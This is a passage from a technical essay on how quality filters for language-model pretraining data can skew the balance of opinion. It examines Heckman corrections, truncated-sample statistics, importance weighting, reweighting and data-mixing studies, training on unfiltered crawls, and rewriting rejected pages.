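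Page length affects selection, since the classifier trained on OpenOrca favoured short documents. But length also depends on format. If supporters of a proposal write more of the long articles and opponents more of the short comments, length is related to viewpoint regardless of the filter, so it cannot serve as the model's exclusion variable.

Failures in text extraction look more promising, because programs usually garble pages for technical reasons. A page whose text is lost completely doesn't help, even if the failures are random, because it never enters the corpus and so adds no second group of retained pages to compare with the first. Partial damage, such as lost paragraph breaks, could lower a page's score and produce a group with a lower retention rate. But extraction problems tend to follow a site's design, and forums, newspapers and personal blogs differ in design and possibly in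 the opinions they contain.

Howe suggests that the site or batch a data point came from is a natural instrument in machine learning. Web sites are a poor choice here because many have a political leaning. Batches would work if a developer assigned pages to them at random and filtered each batch with a different cutoff.

Sometimes a developer releases corpora with different cutoffs, such as the two in *DataDecide* filtered with a DCLM classifier at 10% and 20%. If both come from the same pool, the change of cutoff is unrelated to any page's viewpoint. The extra pages in the looser corpus also show what lies just below the stricter cutoff. But the auditor must extrapolate from a λ of 1.40 to zero, using two points only 0.35 apart. An error of 0.05 in the stricter corpus's average would move the estimate for the pool by 0.2, and the earlier table shows how much error an incorrect distribution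 would add. If the releases draw on crawls from different years, the change of cutoff fails as an instrument, because sites and opinions may have changed between crawls.

Random draws in a sampling rule are the best candidate for a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. The number that GPT-3's filter drew for each page, for example, was unrelated to the page's content. If a developer published these numbers along with the kept pages, the Heckman model would be unnecessary. The filter kept every page whose number was above 1, whatever its score, so those pages are a simple random sample of everything the classifier scored. They make up about 0.2% of the pool under GPT-3's rule. Under the Pile's rule, they make up 12.5% of the pool and about half of the Common Crawl text that the Pile kept.

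An auditor cannot prove that an instrument is valid from the kept pages alone, because validity depends on how the instrument relates to viewpoint in the whole pool. Mai and Wu's program selects which recorded properties to leave out of the outcome equation, based on how well the equation then predicts the observed outcomes and whether the estimated ρ falls in a plausible range. This could help an auditor sort through many candidates, but a variable can improve the fit among kept pages and still be related to viewpoint among the discarded ones.

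A developer who can randomise cutoffs could also label a random sample of the discarded pages, which requires neither an instrument nor an assumption of normality. The Heckman model is therefore most useful to people who cannot read the discarded text, but they are the least able to create a good instrument.

### What if the score and the cutoff are known?

For an outsider, the error u is the part of the classifier's score that metadata does not predict. For an auditor who knows the score and the cutoff, there is no such error. *Learning From Labeled And Unlabeled Data* (Chawla and Karakoulas, 2011) draws this distinction for lenders. Their missing repayment records are MAR if a cutoff on recorded details decided who got a loan, but MNAR if a loan officer's personal judgement did.

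A fixed cutoff causes truncation, meaning that every value outside some region is missing. Francis Galton faced this problem in 1897 when he studied the speeds of American trotting horses, because the register listed only those that could trot a mile in two and a half minutes. He assumed that the speeds of all trotters followed a normal curve and estimated the whole curve from the recorded speeds.

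An auditor could try something similar by fitting a line that relates viewpoint to score above the cutoff and extending it below. In the earlier example, support rises steadily from 50% at the bottom of the pool to 80% at the top, and the filter keeps the top tenth. Even if the auditor knows the relationship is a straight line, labelling 1,000 kept pages would give an estimate of the pool's average support with a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 points would take 100,000 labels. The auditor also cannot tell from the kept pages whether the line bends below the cutoff.

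*Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples* (Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2018) proved that the full distribution can be recovered from truncated data in many dimensions, under two main conditions. The full data must follow a multivariate normal distribution, and the analyst must be able to check whether the selection rule would keep any given point. The algorithm starts with the mean and spread of the kept sample. It repeatedly draws random points from its current guess, discards those that the rule would reject, and adjusts the guess until the remaining points match the kept sample.

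The second condition is realistic for a public classifier. If a company filtered a private crawl with one, an outsider could run the same classifier on any text, or on any point in the embedding space it uses. The number of pages needed is also manageable. The theorem requires a sample size roughly proportional to the square of the number of dimensions, divided by the square of the permitted error. For embeddings of 384 numbers and an error of 0.1, this is on the order of 15 million pages, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

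The weak point is the assumption of a normal distribution. Web pages cluster by subject, format and language, so a single normal distribution would describe them badly. A cluster of informal arguments against a proposal could lie entirely below the cutoff, and the kept pages would then be the same whether that cluster held a thousand pages or a million. The algorithm would estimate what is missing below the cutoff from the shape of the distribution it assumes.

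Daskalakis and colleagues show that if the filter's rule is secret and could have any form, an infinite sample from a one-dimensional normal distribution does not guarantee even a crude estimate. *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation* (2019) shows that estimation becomes possible when the unknown rule belongs to a restricted family. An outsider who knew only that a filter used a cutoff on a linear score might be able to use this result, but would still need the assumption about the distribution.

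### Search rankings and other precedents

Nobody appears to have published a Heckman correction of a language-model corpus. The closest working precedent is in search engines, which learn relevance from users' clicks. Users can click only on results they see, so a relevant document ranked below the top k has no chance of a click, much as a page below a hard threshold has no chance of entering a corpus. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) adapts Heckman's two-step method to this problem. It quotes his remark that selection by data processors works "in much the same fashion as self selection".

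Real click records do not show which unseen documents were relevant, so the researchers simulated clicks on Yahoo data in which experts had rated every document. They fitted a probit model to the shown and hidden documents, each described by 700 features, and used the resulting λ as an extra variable when predicting clicks. They mainly compared this method with a form of importance weighting that corrects for users' tendency to click on higher results.

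When that tendency was weak or absent, the Heckman method ranked relevant documents higher than weighting did. When it was strong, weighting did better on the smaller dataset of 1,266 training queries, but the Heckman method did better on a larger one of 19,944. The Heckman method was also less sensitive to mistaken clicks. With 10% of clicks on irrelevant documents and at most 15 results visible, weighting did worse than no correction.

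This is encouraging for cases where weighting fails because of a hard cutoff, but ranking documents is easier than estimating the balance of opinion. If the model overstated every document's relevance by the same amount, the order would not change, so the test would not detect the error. The same error in a viewpoint score would shift the pool's estimated average by that amount. Ovaisi and colleagues also used no instrument, since the same features appear in both of their equations. They kept the λ term in the scores they ranked by, whereas the standard correction drops it when predicting for the whole population. The rankings may therefore have improved partly because λ was a useful extra feature, rather than because the model removed bias.

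Heckman's original method also expects a continuous outcome, but viewpoint labels are often just "for" or "against". Freedman and Sekhon (2010), in *Endogeneity in Probit Response Models*, warn against the usual two-step procedure when the outcome equation is a probit model. They recommend maximum likelihood, but report serious numerical problems with standard software. Mai and colleagues explain that the inverse Mills ratio does not carry over to classifiers in general. They instead train one model to guess the missing labels and another to estimate each example's chance of selection, then use both to fit the classifier.

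Chawla and Karakoulas used a version of Heckman's model with two linked probit equations. They suggest it might help with web pages, because a person who chooses subjectively which pages to label may produce an unrepresentative set, but their experiments used tabular data, such as records of responses to a charity's mailing. *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) built the correction into models designed to treat groups equally, and it also used ordinary numerical features. *A Bayesian algorithm for sample selection bias correction* (2022) is closer in subject because it concerns measuring public opinion from social media text, but it discusses Heckman's method as background and proposes a different one.

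### From a corrected average to a training corpus

A successful Heckman correction would give an auditor a number, such as the average viewpoint in the pool, but it would not supply any text for a language model to learn from. The outcome equation could predict that a discarded page opposed a proposal without indicating its author's reasons.

A developer might try to build the correction into training by marking each document with its λ. Chawla and Karakoulas describe a related technique that gives a classifier each example's estimated probability of selection as an additional input. The developer would then prompt the language model with a λ of zero to make it write as if nothing had been filtered. Under a strict filter, few if any training documents would have a λ near zero, so the model would have to extrapolate to produce such text.

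The corrected average could instead serve as a target for importance weights. Any uncertainty in the estimate would then carry over to the weights. If support in the pool could plausibly be between 50% and 70%, each opposing page in the corpus of 180 pages in favour and 40 against could need from 1.9 to 4.5 times the weight of a supporting page.

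## What happens when models are trained on reweighted or unfiltered text?

A developer can apply a set of weights in two ways. One is to scale the loss, so that the model trains on each page once but a page with a weight of 3 counts three times as much in the update. The other is to change how often pages appear, either by repeating them or by drawing them at random in proportion to their weights, as CRISP does with clusters.

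Both methods train on the same weighted loss, but scaling is noisier. Training adjusts the network after each batch of text, and the adjustment becomes erratic when a few pages have most of the weight. If every page, unweighted, would move the network by about the same amount, scaling the loss multiplies the average squared size of a page's contribution by n/n_eff, the number of pages divided by the effective sample size. Drawing pages by weight leaves that average unchanged. The factor is 1.3 for the corpus of 180 pages in favour of a proposal and 40 against, and 20 for GPT-3's rule in the hypothetical pool of a million pages.

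A single heavily weighted passage can have a large effect on a training step. Mohri and colleagues trained on batches of 512 passages with 1,024 tokens each. Restoring African American Language in FineWeb-Edu to its level in RedPajama-v2 would take a weight of roughly 200. If one passage in a batch had that weight and the others had a weight of 1, that passage would account for 28% of the adjustment to the model.

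Repeating a page spreads its influence over many batches, but the model may memorise the page instead of learning how pages of that kind vary. *Olmo 3* cites evidence that returns diminish rapidly when documents are repeated more than a few times, and its developers set a limit of seven copies after experiments. Even the weight of 10 for opposing pages in the earlier example would exceed that limit.

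### Do weights wear off?

Weights on the loss can stop having any effect when a network is trained for a long time. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weights that favoured one class by as much as 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a model labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, models trained with very different weights labelled similar proportions of the images as dogs.

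A large network can classify every training image correctly, which leaves it no errors to trade off against each other, so the weights on the examples can lose their influence. Byrd and Lipton found that penalizing large network parameters preserved some of that influence, but how much depended on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the bias the weights are meant to correct. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a theoretical account of why the weights lose influence in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

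When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training data, the models predicted the other class more often, and this imbalance persisted even when the loss was weighted to correct it. When data is plentiful, they suggest discarding examples from the larger class instead. In the 180/40 corpus, discarding 120 of the supporting pages would restore 60% support but leave 100 pages, compared with an effective sample size of 167 for the weighted corpus.

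Weights are more likely to work in pretraining because the model usually goes through its corpus only once. The 7-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* model, for instance, made one pass over 5.93 trillion tokens, although that total included repeated documents. On a single pass without repeats, the model predicts each page before training on it, so it cannot have memorised the answers. The same question may also come before a supportive answer on one page and an opposing answer on another. The model has to assign one probability to support, and the weights help determine whether that is 82% or 60%.

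Conflicting data would not preserve the weights' effect without the limit on passes. Byrd and Lipton also mislabelled 5% of their training images, and the effect still faded because the network memorised the errors. Image classification is very different from pretraining, but the result suggests that weights could lose some of their effect if developers ran short of text and trained on the same corpus many times.

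### Balanced words, unbalanced phrases

Reweighting can also remove a bias from the training data without removing it from the model. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) studied datasets in which individual words predict the answer. In SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The word "nobody" appears in 2,381 training examples, and 2,368 of them are contradictions, so a model can score well by spotting the word.

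The researchers searched for weights that would make every label equally common among the examples containing each word. They did this for thousands of words at once (3,866 in SNLI). The method reduced the average imbalance in three of four datasets, and they fine-tuned models on those three. They also checked how the weights affected 200 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words in each dataset. The table shows the average gap between the actual and desired share of each label.

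| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

To test for bias in the models, the researchers compared accuracy on examples where a word appeared with its usual label and examples where it did not. After reweighting, models fine-tuned on SNLI and QQP were still more accurate on the usual labels, and the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was at most about 1 in 80,000. This evidence of bias was weaker than without reweighting, but still very strong. On QNLI, the evidence was already weak without reweighting and was no longer significant with it. Smaller networks trained from scratch showed strong evidence of bias on all three datasets, so pretraining cannot fully explain the bias.

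Serrano and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the weights had made the word pairs more lopsided, and a model could relearn the old associations from those pairs. Second, the unusual examples lacked variety. To balance the word "nobody" alone, each of the 13 examples that are not contradictions would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction, and a model can learn only a limited amount from 13 examples. The fading that Byrd and Lipton found might also have contributed, since the pretrained models went through the data 15 times.

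These models were classifiers with labelled answers, and the tests measure how certain it is that a bias exists rather than its size. The problem with combinations of attributes would also apply to viewpoints. A developer who balanced support and opposition within each topic, and then within each format, could make informal writing about housing more one-sided.

### Reweighting in recent pretraining

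Developers already reweight pretraining text, but they choose the weights to raise benchmark scores. The recent experiments described here measured benchmark performance, loss or the recall of facts, so they provide only indirect evidence about viewpoints.

Wettig and colleagues showed that a quality filter is partly an implicit choice of topics and formats, and they also tested choosing the mix explicitly. They trained 512 small models on different mixes and used the results to predict which mix would do best on two benchmarks. They then matched that mix by drawing pages at random within each combination of topic and format. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on this text averaged 54.6% on nine tasks, compared with 54.2% for FineWeb-Edu's filter and 55.1% for DCLM's. Combining the mix with FineWeb-Edu's scores raised the average to 56.2%.

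Because the draws were random, the discarded pages are missing at random (MAR) given topic and format. Weights can therefore undo the selection as long as every combination of topic and format keeps some pages. In this experiment, such a corpus performed about as well as one from a widely used quality filter whose selection could not be undone by weighting.

*Olmo 3* uses the quality score again, ranking pages within each of 24 topics. Each topic gets its own version of the curve described earlier, which sets how often pages from each quality tier appear in training. In the published example, the curve drops the bottom 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times. *Olmo 3* reports that when 250 billion tokens were needed from a pool of a trillion, repeating the best pages worked better than taking the top quarter.

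Ranking within topics prevents the classifier from discarding a whole topic, but it doesn't protect a viewpoint within one. Of the 9.67 billion web documents that reached this stage, 3.15 billion contributed to the final mix. The repetition also adds to the bias, because it gives extra weight to the pages that were already most likely to survive. In the earlier example, support for a proposal rises steadily from 50% at the bottom of the pool to 80% at the top. If a developer drops the bottom 40%, includes the top 5% seven times and includes everything else once, support in the corpus is 74%, compared with 65% in the pool. Keeping only the top tenth gives 78.5%.

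*ToReMi* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) scales the loss instead. Every 100 training steps, it compares the average loss on each topic with the average across topics. At first it raises the weights of topics that the model predicts badly, up to a maximum of 5. After 4,000 steps it lowers the weights of such topics, to as little as 0.1, on the theory that text still hard to predict is probably noise. On a model with 124 million parameters, the method reduced loss faster than ordinary training, but results on individual tasks were mixed. A variant that used only the first stage improved judgements of grammar by 5.78%, while ordinary training did better on some tests of meaning and inference.

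Weighting by topic, like weighting by domain, does not change the balance of opinion within each topic. The second stage could also do harm, because a topic may be hard to predict when many of its authors write in a dialect that is rare elsewhere in the corpus.

Another approach is to select for variety. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, represent each document as a vector z and score it by how much it would add to the documents already chosen:

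ℓ(z) = zᵀ G⁻¹ z, where G = XᵀX/n + λI.

The rows of X are the vectors of the n chosen documents, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The score is high when z points in a direction that few of the chosen documents share. The researchers trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens selected by this method, by DCLM's quality classifier, or at random. Both selective methods kept 40% of the pool. The researchers repeated the comparison with a training mix that was 30% code. Bits per byte is a form of loss, so lower is better.

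| Web text | Accuracy on seven tasks, web only (%) | Bits per byte on code, web only | Accuracy, code added (%) | Bits per byte on code, code added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for variety | 48.9 | 2.56 | 49.9 | 0.625 |
| DCLM classifier | 50.2 | 2.67 | 51.5 | 0.637 |
| Random | 47.7 | 2.73 | 49.3 | 0.645 |

The quality classifier scored best on general benchmarks but lower on code than the variety method, which favors unusual pages, even after the researchers added a large amount of code from another source. Ma and colleagues attribute the lower code score to the classifier's failure to keep enough web pages about programming. Random selection scored even lower on code, which complicates that explanation. The test therefore does not show that the classifier made the model worse at code than having no quality filter.

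Selecting for variety also doesn't reproduce the pool's original distribution. A method that favors rare directions in embedding space gives unusual pages more than their original share, which could make a fringe opinion look common. It may also miss differences of opinion, since embeddings of web pages seem to reflect topic far more than format, and two pages that disagree about the same proposal can have similar embeddings.

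### How rare can text be before a model ignores it?

Real models can respond abruptly to changes in the training mix, whereas the formula for what a perfect model learns implies that slightly more text on one side makes the model only slightly more likely to produce such text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) mixed invented biographies into FineWeb-Edu and tested whether models could recall facts such as a person's birthplace. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% of the training text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model with four times as many biographies recalled almost nothing at 30% and about 80% of the facts at 40%.

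More training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the smaller model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. The paper attributes this to limited capacity. A model minimizes its total loss by using its capacity where it reduces loss the most, so it doesn't store rare facts until they appear often enough. The threshold is lower for larger models.

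A modest increase in weight, such as tripling the weight of a rare kind of text, could therefore have no effect if the result is still below the threshold. Gu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to train on a random subset of the biographies, so that each remaining fact came up more often. The other was to add versions that state the facts more compactly.

The thresholds probably do not apply directly to opinions. A model needs a lot of capacity to store hundreds of thousands of unrelated birthplaces, whereas the share of pages that support a proposal is a single number. Tice and colleagues changed their models' behaviour substantially with synthetic documents that made up about 1% of training. The particular arguments and cases that opponents cite are more like the biographies, so a small model might learn how common opposition is without learning the reasons for it.

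### Training on the whole crawl

Mohri and colleagues investigated whether a developer with enough computing power needs a filter. They drew 670 million tokens at random from a crawl of 240 trillion and made five filtered versions of the sample. Three used filters described earlier: the English-language filter, the full set of rule-based filters, and DCLM's whole pipeline, which kept only 2.1% of the text. The other two each used a single rule. A check for common English words, such as "the" and "with", kept 50.4%, and a limit on repeated lines and phrases kept 45.3%.

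They trained models of several sizes on each version, with many passes through the text, and compared the best loss each version achieved. With 15 million parameters, the unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking any filter except DCLM's. With 330 million or more, it eventually beat all five. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text. The researchers measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic educational texts, all of which resemble filtered text more than a raw crawl, so the comparison favoured the filters. Benchmark results were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

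DCLM's filter left only about 14 million tokens, so it might have performed poorly only because there was too little text. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-filtered text, more than the rule-based filters had kept. The unfiltered text and the looser filters still did better, given a large enough model and enough training.

Large models even benefited from text that looks worthless. The researchers shuffled the words within extra web pages and added these pages to the pool in amounts up to eight times its size. Models with 330 million parameters eventually did better on every mixture except the largest than on the original pool. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris", and a large enough model may be able to learn from them without confusing them with ordinary prose.

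The advantage disappeared for the first token of a document, when nothing yet indicates whether the words are in order. The same limit would affect opinions. A large model trained on unfiltered text might distinguish comment threads from articles when the prompt makes the format clear, but in response to a question without that context, it would reproduce the mixture in the crawl.

### Tolerance for odd topics, but not for false answers

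Mohri and colleagues expect large models to tolerate unwanted text on irrelevant subjects or in strange formats, because it doesn't change the right continuation of a given sentence. They do not expect models to tolerate text that gives the wrong continuation. For example, a model trained on many statements that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital.

They argue that such text is fairly rare. For four subjects from the MMLU benchmark, they searched the crawl for pages that matched keywords from the questions, and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The other three subjects were even more lopsided. The researchers call this a very brief study, and they deliberately chose subjects with distinctive keywords. The results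 might differ for topics such as nutrition or election fraud.

They also derive when a filter should help. Let p be the share of relevant text that gives the correct answer, and let R be the rate at which the filter keeps incorrect text divided by the rate at which it keeps correct text. In their simplified model, filtering lowers the loss on the correct answer by

−ln(p + (1 − p)R).

This is positive only if R is below 1, meaning that the filter removes errors more readily than correct text. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of opinion. If p is 0.6 and R is one third, the expression in brackets is 0.733, and the share of correct text rises from 60% to 0.6/0.733, or 82%. Filtering is meant to produce this rise on factual questions, but the same rise is the bias when the question is disputed and "correct" is replaced by "in favour".

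The distinction also means that we should not expect larger models to correct a filter's effect on opinion. A filter that keeps one side's pages more often changes which continuation follows a given prompt, and Mohri and colleagues expect this kind of change to matter at any model size.

Their measurements could not have detected such a bias, because even a change from 60% to 82% barely affects the average loss. Their results support the claim that large models can learn from unfiltered text, but do not show what opinions those models would express.

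### The cost of keeping everything

Unfiltered text takes more training to outperform filtered text when the pool is larger. A 1-billion-parameter model did better on unfiltered text than on text selected by rule-based filters after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes for 2 billion tokens and ten for 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model never reached that point with the largest pool.

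Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes through the pool. In both cases, the crossover falls near 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of training. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training runs they cite, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. They also cite a forecast that runs will reach 10^29 FLOPs by 2030.

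They approximate training compute as 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, so the first method implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained on the crawl about 40 times over, and the second implies about 170 trillion parameters. Both projections extend results from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large, which would also contain many more duplicates. The projections compare the crawl only with the rule-based filters, so they give no crossover for DCLM's stricter pipeline. The experiments also left out post-training and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and may be harmed more by poor data.

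Training on everything is the cleanest way to avoid filtering bias. Every page in the pool has a retention probability of 1, so positivity holds and the developer needs no weights. The model then learns the balance of opinion in the crawl, including its campaign sites and mass-produced pages. A developer who wanted a different target distribution would still have to reweight.

A developer could also drop only the last steps of the pipeline, stopping after the rule-based filters. This would keep about six times as much text and avoid the quality classifier. Very short pages and pages in other languages would still be missing. The extra text would need deduplication, or an article that a campaign copied to a thousand sites would count a thousand times.

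### Keeping a random share of the rejects

A less resource-intensive option is to keep the filter but randomly let through some pages it would otherwise reject, as GPT-3's rule did, so that reweighting can in principle recover the distribution of the unfiltered pool.

If the filter keeps the top tenth of pages, fully restoring the original distribution means giving the other nine tenths 90% of the total weight, so most of the training would go to the kind of text the developer wanted to avoid. If the developer kept only one reject in 100, each would need a weight of 100. A pool of 1,000 pages would then yield a corpus of 109 pages with an effective sample size of 11. To stay within *Olmo 3*'s limit of seven copies, the developer would have to keep one reject in seven, and rejects would then make up 56% of the pages even before weighting.

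Correcting only the balance of opinion takes much less. Weighting failed in the earlier case where the filter dropped all 300 informal opposing pages. If the developer adds back a random tenth of that filter's 780 rejects, the training set gains an average of 42 supporting pages and 36 opposing ones, 30 of them informal. Support falls from 82% to 74%, and giving each opposing page about twice the weight of a supporting page lowers it to 60%. Informal opposition would still be under-represented among the opposing pages, but the model would have some examples of it.

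The drawback is 78 additional pages in a corpus of 220, and the classifier scored all 78 badly. Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that large models could be trained on such text without much harm, though their models made many passes through a small pool. Nobody appears to have tested this design on viewpoints.

### Rewriting rejected pages

A developer could instead have a language model rewrite rejected pages so that they pass the filter. Some of Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's Wikipedia-style rewrites crossed FineWeb-Edu's cutoff. If the classifier rejected an argument only because of its style, rewriting could return it to the corpus.

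*Olmo 3* used rewriting to improve text that was already selected. For example, a language model rewrote a curated set of mathematical web pages, and adding the result late in training raised scores on a mathematics benchmark by 18.5 points. Rewriting did not always help. *Olmo 3* left out four of the five sets of synthetic text it considered from another dataset, Nemotron-CC, after finding them worse than natural text.

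Rewriting text to make facts easier to learn raises benchmark scores but may preserve opinions poorly. For one dataset, *Olmo 3* used GPT-4o mini to turn discussions from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. This works for questions with one right answer, but when people in a thread disagree about a proposal, there is no right answer to mark, so the rewriting model would have to leave out the disagreement or pick a side.

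Even a careful rewrite changes what a model can learn from a text. If a model rewrites a page of African American Language in the style of Wikipedia, the argument may survive, but another model can no longer learn the dialect from that page. The rewriting model could also soften an angry argument or omit a claim it has learned to treat as doubtful. If it did this more to one side of a debate, it would introduce a new bias that isn't reflected in the retention probabilities.

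A developer could check for this by having readers label the viewpoint of a sample of pages before and after rewriting, without telling them which version they are reading. If the two labels match equally often for both sides, the rewriting has probably not shifted the balance. The developer would also need to compare how often each side's rewritten pages pass the filter, since pages that still score below the cutoff remain excluded.
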